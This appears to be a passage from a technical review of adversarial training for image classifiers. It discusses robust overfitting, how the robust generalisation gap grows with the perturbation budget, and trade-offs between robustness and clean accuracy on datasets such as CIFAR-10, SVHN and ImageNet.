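To see how much data a network needs to become robust, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers). They used several training radii and attacked every network at several test radii with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and test radius, they plotted the best accuracy any network achieved. At almost every test radius above zero, the best network was one trained at the largest radius.

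The curves for larger test radii are lower, as they must be for any fixed set of classifiers. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy also took significantly more training images under attack than without one. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These results agree with the Gaussian model, but the curves show only test accuracy, so they do not measure the generalisation gap.

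Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether thresholding helps on real images, as it does in their binary model. They replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, max(x − ε, 0) and max(x − (1 − ε), 0). For ε below one half, both filters output zero for a black pixel that an attack has brightened by up to ε, so the attack on that pixel has no effect. With these filters, the networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. Even without adversarial training, a network with the filters was nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best known at the time. On CIFAR-10, where most pixels are neither black nor white, the filters made no significant difference.

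### Robust overfitting

Training a network long after it has fitted its training set usually does not make it worse on clean test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that prolonged adversarial training can raise robust test error. In a typical CIFAR-10 run of 200 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) to a tenth after 100 passes. Robust test error dropped briefly and then rose for most of the remaining run, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

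For each training run, the table compares the network that had the lowest robust test error with the final network. All the networks were trained with PGD.

| Data | Norm and radius | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise in robust error | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points | −0.2 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 points | −0.2 |
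| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 points | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 points | +2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points | +13.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 points | +23.1 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Rice and colleagues give three different values for its ℓ2 radius (76/255, 128/255 and 3), but only 3 makes sense with their attack, which takes steps of length 0.5. The ImageNet results are less stable than the others. In the ℓ∞ run, robust error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five passes.

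In five of the eight runs, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so the whole rise came from boundary risk. In the ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10, boundary risk grew from 29.3 to 38.0 points while clean test accuracy improved slightly.

On the three smaller datasets, robust error rose less under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack. This difference in overfitting could come from the size of the budget or from the norm. The experiments cannot separate the two effects because they do not include two radii in the same norm on the same data. Neither ball contains the other, since a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is more than three times as far from its centre as any point in the ℓ2 ball, but the ℓ2 attack can change a single pixel far more.

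Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, using a smaller network, ResNet-18. Stopping early, at a point chosen with 1,000 held-out images, gave a robust error of 46.9%. Without early stopping, the final error was 48.8% with cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Reducing the learning rate gradually did not prevent overfitting. Wider networks had lower robust error, but their final error was still higher than their best.

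They also compared penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the weights. Yin and colleagues did not make this comparison in their MNIST experiments. The linear theory often favours the ℓ1 penalty under an ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ1 penalty gave the lower final error, 53.0% against 55.2% for ℓ2, but at the best point in each run the ℓ2 penalty gave the lower error, 46.4% against 48.6%. These results give little support to the idea that the ℓ1 norm is the right one to limit in deep networks.

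### Networks trained at a series of budgets

The most direct test of how the gap depends on ε is to train a separate network at each budget and attack it at that same budget. In the 2022 paper that contains their stability theorem, Xiao and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, at ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 grey levels out of 255. One set of runs used a constant learning rate of 0.01 to match the theorem. In these runs, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets late in training, so robust overfitting does not require a sudden cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues also found that overfitting began before the first cut on SVHN, where their learning rate also started at 0.01.

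Xiao and colleagues also compared the shape of the decline with their theory. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, T. At large budgets, the fall was closer to √T. They relate the two shapes to their upper and lower bounds. A simpler explanation is that accuracy cannot fall below zero, so every decline must eventually flatten, and faster ones flatten sooner. We cannot tell from the curves which explanation is right.

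Wang and colleagues measured the gap itself in ResNet-18 networks trained at budgets from 0 to 8/255 on the same three datasets and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The gap was already large at 2/255 and kept increasing with ε. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it also grew throughout training, even during the first 100 passes, when robust test accuracy was still improving. They attribute the large gap at 2/255 to the constants that multiply ε in their stability bound, such as the sensitivity of the gradient to the input. But they did not measure these constants, so the experiment supports only the claim that the gap grows with ε.

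*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a trend in the same direction. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, robust overfitting was mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger budgets.

These papers plot their sweeps without giving numerical values, so the exact shape of the growth is hard to establish. But the VGG-19 results on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues rule out linear growth over a wide range of budgets. The gap rose from about 10 points at a budget of zero to 59 at 8/255, an average of about 6 points per grey level. At that rate it would reach 100 points, the largest possible value, just below 15/255, so its growth must slow before then.

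In *Concave Certificates*, the gap for small MNIST networks was often a concave function of ε, which also suggests that its growth slows as ε increases. Deeper and wider networks did not have much larger gaps, contrary to what many norm-based bounds suggest. Images with 196 pixels gave a larger gap than images with 3,136. Yin and colleagues had found the opposite for linear classifiers, so the effect of image size on linear models does not carry over to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

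None of these sweeps shows where the gap starts to shrink. As long as a network fits all its attacked training images, its gap equals its robust test error. The gap shrinks only when training accuracy falls faster than test accuracy as ε grows. At 8/255, VGG-19 still fitted 99.98% of the attacked training images, so for a network of that size the turning point probably lies at a larger budget. A smaller network, or one trained with early stopping, could reach it at a smaller budget.

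### Why fitting can do more harm at a larger radius

One possible cause of the gap is wrong labels. In adversarial training, a network is trained to give every point in the ball around a training image the label of that image. If the label is wrong, a network that fits it is wrong throughout the ball. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) explains that the harm extends further under attack. A clean test input is affected if it lies within ε of the mislabelled point, but an attacked input can be affected from up to 2ε away, because the adversary can move it by up to ε to bring it into the ball.

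Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, and ten widely separated training points have wrong labels. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in the plane is a square with sides of length 2ε. On correctly labelled new inputs, a network that is wrong only in the balls around these ten points has a clean error of 10 × (2ε)² and a robust error of 10 × (4ε)².

| Radius ε | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
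| 0.005 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 6.4% |

If every other training point is more than 2ε from these ten, the network makes no errors on the attacked training set, so the last column is also the robust generalisation gap. Doubling ε makes the gap four times as large in two dimensions, and 2^d times as large in d dimensions.

This calculation cannot apply literally to photographs. At ε = 8/255, 2ε is 16 grey levels, and two different photographs almost never agree that closely at every pixel, so hardly any CIFAR-10 test image lies within 2ε of a mislabelled training image. If wrong labels cause the gap there, they must change the network's output well outside the ε-balls around the mislabelled images. The theory also assumes that ε is less than a third of the separation distance between training points, which leaves room for the output to change between balls. Under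 this assumption, infinitely many networks fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and still have good robust test performance. The account explains how fitting can do harm, but not why training would produce a harmful solution.

A larger radius may also create wrong labels, because the attack can make an image look more like another class while training keeps the original label. The same paper cites experiments suggesting that this label noise increases with the training radius and contributes to robust overfitting.

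Another explanation is the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) found in experiments that a larger ε gave sharper curvature and higher robust test error. After the learning rate is cut, gradient descent moves around less and the weights settle into a narrower region, especially where the curvature is sharp. This narrower distribution of weights loosens a PAC-Bayesian bound. The paper's ablations, which vary one part of the set-up at a time, suggest that sharper curvature is a main cause of the late rise in robust error, but gradient noise also changes with ε and could also be a cause.

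### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The gap can vary widely at a single budget. The table lists results on CIFAR-10 for networks tested at the radius used in training. The last row gives the approximate figures that Xiao and colleagues (2026) quote for the improved training methods of 2020 and 2021.

| Network | Radius | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
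| VGG-19 | 0 | 100% | 89.6% | 10.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 8/255 | 99.98% | 41.1% | 58.9 points |
| Wide residual network, 2018 | 8/255 | nearly 100% | 47% | about 53 points |
| Improved methods, 2020–2021 | 8/255 | about 80% | about 60% | about 20 points |

At a budget of 8/255, the gap ranges from about 20 to 59 points, so comparing budgets while also changing the network or the training method could show almost any trend.

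Raising only the test radius can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how the network was trained. At a test radius of 8/255, the VGG-19 network trained at that radius has a much wider gap than on clean images, while the gap of the network trained without attacks falls to zero. A sweep over test radii with one fixed network therefore measures something different from a sweep in which each network is trained at its test radius.

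A theorem in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) implies that robustness on test images generally requires a somewhat larger radius in training than in testing. The practical benefit can be small. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the training radius from 8.8/255 to 9.6/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 only from 51.65% to 51.81%.

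Some PGD settings can make the attack more likely to miss the worst perturbation at large budgets. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255. This is enough to cross the whole ball at a radius of 8/255, but above 10/255 an attack that starts at a random point cannot always reach the opposite side. If a sweep over ε kept the step size fixed, attacks at the largest budgets would be relatively weak, and robust error could appear to level off when it had not. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this by making the step size proportional to ε.

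Small differences between implementations of PGD can matter when trends are small. One network in the experiments of Rice and colleagues had a robust error of 42.3% under another group's implementation and 43.2% under their own. Single-step attacks can give much more misleading results, because a network trained on them can learn to resist only that attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Its training accuracy looks high until someone runs PGD on the training images. Robust overfitting shows up only on new images.

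Robust overfitting is worse at larger budgets, so the gap grows faster with ε when measured at the end of long training runs than at the networks' best checkpoints. Early stopping narrows the gap by keeping test accuracy higher and giving the network less time to fit the training images. Measuring at either point is reasonable, but a sweep over ε must use the same convention throughout.

A small network may be unable to fit the training images at a large perturbation radius ε, which narrows its gap without making it more robust. For SVHN, Schmidt and colleagues added a larger network to reach good accuracy against larger perturbations. This makes sense for finding the best possible accuracy, but it would confuse a comparison of gaps, because model size would change along with ε.

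Changing the images can also change the gap at a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues tested this with poisoning attacks, which alter images slightly so that networks trained on them do not become robust to attacks on ordinary images. They poisoned both the training and test images by up to 8/255 and trained at a radius of 4/255. Several of the attacks narrowed the gap on the poisoned images. One explanation is that poisoning adds simple patterns that a network easily learns and then recognises in the poisoned test images. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning reduced both the gap and robust test accuracy.

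### More images

If the gap comes from too little data, more training images should reduce it. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can label the extra images, as in the Gaussian example, because clean accuracy needs less data than robust accuracy.

When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 automatically labelled images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the lowest robust error during training fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. This was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and it worked only with early stopping. Without early stopping, robust error fluctuated so much late in training that it averaged 47.1% over the last five passes, about the same as with early stopping and no extra images.

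*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* found a similar improvement. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES is a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues that balances clean error against boundary risk.

| Training method and radius | CIFAR-10 images only | With extra unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
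| Adversarial training, 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| Adversarial training, 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 51.91% | 59.45% |

These gains of about 7 points are much smaller than one would expect from the Gaussian model. In the worked example with 10,000 coordinates, going from one training example to four reduced robust error at ε = 0.25 from 53% to 0.03%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on eleven times as many images still misclassified about 40% of attacked test images. The extra images may differ from those in CIFAR-10, and some of their labels are wrong. Part of the remaining error may also come from the limits of the networks, or from images that no classifier could label robustly at this radius.

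A smaller gap does not always mean an equal gain in robustness. Between the 2018 network and the improved methods of 2020 and 2021, the gap on CIFAR-10 fell by about 33 points, from 53 to 20. Higher robust test accuracy accounted for 13 of these points, and the other 20 came from lower robust training accuracy, which dropped from nearly 100% to about 80%.

These accuracies are several years old. Researchers have since used generative models to produce extra training images instead of collecting them. Wang and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that adversarial training needs more data: *Improving robustness using generated data*, by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), and *Better diffusion models further improve adversarial training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023). Diffusion models create images by removing noise step by step. The 2023 paper found that better diffusion models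 lead to more robust classifiers, so the quality of the extra images matters as well as their number.

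## What a larger training radius does to accuracy on clean data

Training a network to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that, compared with standard training on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean test accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bounds on the robust generalisation gap do not predict this loss, because they limit the difference between one classifier's results on training and test data, while the loss is a difference between two classifiers on the same test data.

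### A bound without a radius

At ε = 0, the Rademacher bound given earlier limits the natural risk of every classifier in a fixed hypothesis class, however the learner found it. The bound does not depend on the training radius, so the radius can affect clean accuracy only by changing which classifier the learner picks.

Both networks in the comparison classified every clean training image correctly, so this bound is the same for both. Their clean test errors were 4.8% and 12.7%, so the entire loss of clean accuracy was an increase in the natural generalisation gap.

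A bound on adversarial risk also bounds clean error, since R_0 never exceeds R_ε. But this bound is very loose for the adversarially trained network, which had a robust error of 54.2% and a clean error of 12.7%.

A learner may pick a classifier that is less accurate on clean data for two reasons. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk may not have the lowest natural risk, even with unlimited data. Or one classifier may minimise both risks, but adversarial training on a finite sample finds a worse one.

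### When the most robust classifier is less accurate

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which unlimited data does not help. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label y = ±1 with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak coordinates, each Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With η = 3/√d, the sign of the weak coordinates' average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong coordinate if p = 0.95.

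An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η can move the mean of every weak coordinate from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the other class, while the strong coordinate barely changes. A very accurate classifier has to follow the weak coordinates when they conflict with the strong one, and the attack makes them conflict on 95% of inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

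The best robust classifier changes gradually as ε grows. It sums the weak coordinates with a weight proportional to η − ε and adds the sign of the strong coordinate with a fixed weight. The table gives its accuracy for d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95.

| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 0.015 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.024 | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.03 up to 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

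Almost all the loss in clean accuracy occurs as ε approaches η. Beyond that point the classifier gives no weight to the weak coordinates, and a larger budget doesn't reduce clean accuracy further until the adversary can also erase the strong coordinate.

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller for smoother problems. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allowed the learner to use any classifier. They compared the decision boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural risk. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most of order ε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order √ε apart if it has corners. These bounds require the difference between the class densities to grow steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary.

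These distances also limit the clean loss. Close to the Bayes boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so predicting the less likely one adds little natural risk. Moving the boundary by a distance t adds natural risk of order t². The clean loss within the region is therefore at most of order ε² for a smooth boundary and of order ε for one with corners.

A larger training radius can have little effect on clean accuracy, as in the earlier example of one-dimensional Gaussian classes with means ±1 and standard deviation 0.5. If only 30% of inputs are positive, instead of half, the attack moves the best threshold away from the negative class. The clean error of the most robust classifier is 2.05% at ε = 0, 2.07% at 0.25 and 2.26% at 0.5.

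Morris and colleagues extended their result to finite samples, but only when the number of examples n is at least of order ε^(−Cd), where d is the dimension and C is a constant between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is between 10^15 and 10^30 examples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks trained on images.

The effect on clean accuracy can also depend on the learner's model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify a new input from labelled examples supplied with it. In all but the simplest version of the data model, adversarial training at any ε above zero leaves an excess clean error that remains even with unlimited data.

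### Whether the classes are too close together

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that common training radii are too large for some images. In their example, a perturbation of 8/255 makes a bird from the CIFAR-10 training set resemble a deer. A network that labels every image within that radius of the bird "bird" would misclassify any real deer image among them.

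Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Data | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(The last two rows exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images.) All the distances exceed 2ε, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. Test images are also more than 2ε from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues proved that if a whole distribution is separated in this way, assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible image gives perfect clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' problem is not separated in this way, because its Gaussian coordinates can take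 any value in either class.

Balls around data points of different classes can overlap without reducing clean accuracy. If points of different classes are always more than ε apart, but some are less than 2ε apart, perfect robustness may be impossible. Even so, some classifier has both the lowest adversarial risk and no clean errors. It can be built by taking any classifier with the lowest adversarial risk and correcting its label at each data point it misclassifies. These corrections don't harm robustness, because no point of another class lies within ε of the corrected point. On CIFAR-10, no training image comes within ε of an image from another class until ε reaches about 54/255.

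Some of the balls do contain images that people would put in a different class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of them. This limits the robust accuracy possible against such attacks, but it reduces clean accuracy only if similar images also occur without an attacker, which the measured distances suggest is rare.

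### How correct extra information can hurt

Raghunathan et al. (2019) therefore look for the cause in finite data. They construct a one-dimensional regression problem in which almost all inputs are whole numbers and the target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. A few inputs are shifted by ±ε, with ε below one half. The true function is a staircase, and shifts this small do not change the target, so the best predictor is also perfectly stable under them.

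With 40 noisy examples, standard training fits a nearly straight line. The line is wrong between whole numbers, but few test inputs lie there. Adversarial training has to keep its prediction flat around each training point, so it fits a complicated staircase. Where whole numbers are missing from the sample, the steps are in the wrong places, and its clean test error is higher than that of standard training. With 25,000 examples, the sample contains every whole number. Adversarial training then has the lower clean error, because it also predicts the few test inputs between whole numbers correctly.

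The training problem is convex, so failure to find the minimum cannot explain the difference. The outcome depends on whether the stable function is more complicated than the one standard training finds. When Raghunathan and colleagues used the same target for every input, the stable function became a flat line, and adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size.

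Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the same effect occurs in linear regression with three coordinates. A small change to their example turns the extra data into a perturbation that preserves the label. In the changed example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The perturbed input (t, t, 1 − t) has the same label for every t. The learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits its data.

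- Without the perturbed input, it chooses (0, 0, 1).
- With the perturbed input, the first two weights must add up to 1, so it chooses (½, ½, 1).

Suppose the three coordinates of new inputs are uncorrelated, and the first has mean square 1 and the second has mean square 4. The clean squared error is 1 for the first solution and (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 for the second. Adding a correct example has made the predictor worse, because the shortest solution spreads weight onto the second coordinate, where the same weight error adds four times as much to the squared error as on the first. If both coordinates had mean square 1, the error would instead fall from 1 to 0.5.

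The perturbation size, t, does not appear in either solution. In this example, the clean error jumps from 1 to 1.25 as soon as t is above zero and then stays the same, so a smaller nonzero radius would not reduce it.

For linear regression without label noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the loss of clean accuracy. The method first trains a standard predictor, then trains a robust predictor with a penalty for disagreeing with the standard one on unlabelled inputs. The robust predictor has no more clean error than the standard one, and its robust error is as low as possible. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training had lower clean and robust error than ordinary adversarial training at every sample size tested, and it helped most when labelled images were scarce.

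Experiments with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, provide further evidence for a finite-data cause. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to two robust training methods, the gaps between training and test accuracy narrowed and clean test accuracy rose.

### When more data helps and when it hurts

More data does not always improve the clean accuracy of a robust classifier. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied its clean loss in the Gaussian model of Chen and colleagues, where the loss is minus the signed score. If every coordinate has mean μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, they distinguish three regimes:

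- With a weak adversary, ε well below μ, every added example reduces the clean loss.
- With a medium adversary, ε slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again.
- With a strong adversary, ε at or above μ, the loss rises once the sample is large enough.

Both papers rely on the same formula for the robust classifier, and this formula is wrong. Let u be the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels, and let no weight exceed 1 in absolute value. The average training score under attack is

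⟨w, u⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

If |u_j| is above ε, the best weight w_j is sign(u_j). If it is below ε, the best weight is zero, because any other value lowers the score. The published formula gives w_j the opposite sign from u_j in this case, which is the worst possible choice.

The table shows the effect for one coordinate with μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the values Min and colleagues use in their simulation. It gives the average signed score on clean data, which is the negative of the clean loss. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 means the classifier ignores the input.

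| Examples n | Standard | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

With the correct minimiser, the medium regime disappears. More data improves the clean score at every ε below μ, although very slowly when ε is close to μ. The strong regime remains for ε above μ. There, a small sample often makes |u_j| look larger than it is, so the learner keeps the weight. With more data, the estimate falls below ε and the learner drops the weight. This improves the adversarial loss but makes the classifier useless on clean data.

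Chen and colleagues' main conclusions about the difference in clean loss between robust and standard classifiers also still hold. When ε is above μ, the difference grows with every added training example, although its limit is half the published value. When ε is below μ, the difference first grows and then shrinks. At ε = 0.9 it peaks at about 24 examples, and the peak moves to larger training sets as ε approaches μ.

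Clean error may still rise and then fall with other losses. Min and colleagues simulated threshold classifiers with the 0–1 loss on two Gaussian classes with means ±1 and standard deviation 1. Clean error rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1, and kept rising for larger budgets.

They also constructed a problem with the 0–1 loss that has an exact answer. The inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and all 2N points are equally likely. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column, using zero where it has no data.

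If ε is below 2μ, the classifier makes no clean errors. If ε is above 2μ, a positive training point pushes the boundary in its column below −μ, so the classifier mislabels the negative point there. A negative training point does the reverse. Even when the sample contains both points in a column, the classifier can protect only one, so every column in the sample contributes one clean error. The expected clean error is therefore

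½ · ( 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n ).

With ten columns, the gap is 5% after one example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as more examples are added. The balls around the two points in a column overlap once ε exceeds μ, but clean accuracy falls only when the ball around one point contains the other point.

### Clean accuracy at a series of radii

Hou and Liu (2026) trained separate networks at five ℓ∞ radii in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. The table gives the clean test accuracies for ResNet-18 and a larger wide residual network (WRN).

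| Data and network | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 95.4% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 66.1% | 61.1% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 78.4% | 74.5% | 71.4% | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 55.4% | 51.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN | 69.8% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 64.4% | 59.8% |

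Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the training radius, but not at a constant rate. On CIFAR-100, increasing the radius from 0 to 1/255 lowers ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 5.6 points, while each further increase of 1/255 between 4/255 and 8/255 lowers it by about 1.4. On Tiny-ImageNet, the first increase lowers the same model's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, and it raises accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 from 35% to 53%.

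Hou and Liu also trained a single network that receives the budget as an extra input, which avoids training a separate network for each budget. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 version reached 93.9% clean accuracy with the budget set to zero and 45.2% robust accuracy with it set to 8/255. These figures come from different settings, so they do not show that one classifier can achieve both.

Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255 and found the same trade-off. They then gave each training image its own radius, which grows when the network withstands an attack on that image and shrinks otherwise. The table shows results for ResNet-18 at a test radius of 8/255.

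| Data | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.2% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chosen per image | 87.3% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 55.1% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Chosen per image | 63.9% | 17.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the per-image method raised clean accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.2. In Hou and Liu's experiments, halving the radius for all images raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered robust accuracy by 6.5. The per-image method was less successful on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained with it gained about 12 points of clean accuracy compared with training at 16/255, but lost 13 points of robust accuracy at that radius.

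Balaji and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller radii for images near a class boundary. However, their method shrinks the radius for any image that is hard for the network to classify, whether or not another class is nearby. It also trains on the unattacked version of every image the network currently misclassifies. Either of these could raise clean accuracy even if the classes did not overlap.

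The effect of small increases in the radius is harder to measure. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports clean accuracies of 84.9%, 82.1% and 83.6% on CIFAR-10 for training radii of 8, 8.8 and 9.6 grey levels. The first figure varied by 1.2 points between training runs, so these results do not establish a trend. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the results were more stable. Clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.2% and then 89.4% as the radius grew, while robust accuracy rose by less than half a point.

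### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. Like data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images, it discourages the network from relying on accidental details. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate on clean data than the standard one.

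Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped on MNIST, most of all with small samples. But their adversarially trained network did not fall behind with more images, and both kinds of training reached about the same low error. They attribute the different result to a better choice of initial weights. The accuracy loss seen on MNIST with larger samples may therefore come at least partly from difficulties in training.

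In an extreme case of linear regression, the training set is a single Gaussian input x and its noisy label y. Standard training sets the weight to y/x, which can be enormous when x is close to zero. Chen and colleagues proved that the standard predictor's expected clean error is infinite, while the robust predictor's is finite.

### Whether more data closes the difference on images

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they used more of the training set. They extrapolated that enough data should remove it. In line with this trend, the extra unlabelled images mentioned above raised the clean accuracy of a wide residual network trained at 8/255 from 84.9% to 90.9%. Hou and Liu's standard network of the same design reached 95.4%, so the difference fell from about 10.5 points to 4.5.

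Later robust networks come closer still to the clean accuracy of standard ones, but a difference remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks, published between 2018 and 2024, with standard ones. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy for the robust networks whose exact design also has a published result with standard training.

| Data and test radius | Average clean loss |
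|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points |

These averages include many older networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ∞ comparison had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. Standard wide residual networks reach about 95% to 96% clean accuracy, so the robust network loses roughly 2 points. The best standard network of any design reaches 99.5%, but part of that difference comes from the design. Comparisons with older standard results can understate the loss, because many robust networks train on extra images that the standard ones did not have.

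More data has therefore removed most of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that much of it came from limited training data. The remaining 2 points could have the same cause, or they could reflect a real conflict between natural and adversarial risk. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to 300 million synthetic images and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, but they did not predict how much clean accuracy would be lost.

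### Clean accuracy and the robust gap compared

As the training radius grows, clean accuracy often falls while the robust generalisation gap widens. Other changes can improve one and worsen the other, as long training did in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

| Change | Clean test accuracy | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training radius | Usually falls, but can rise when data are scarce | Grows at common radii and shrinks at very large ones |
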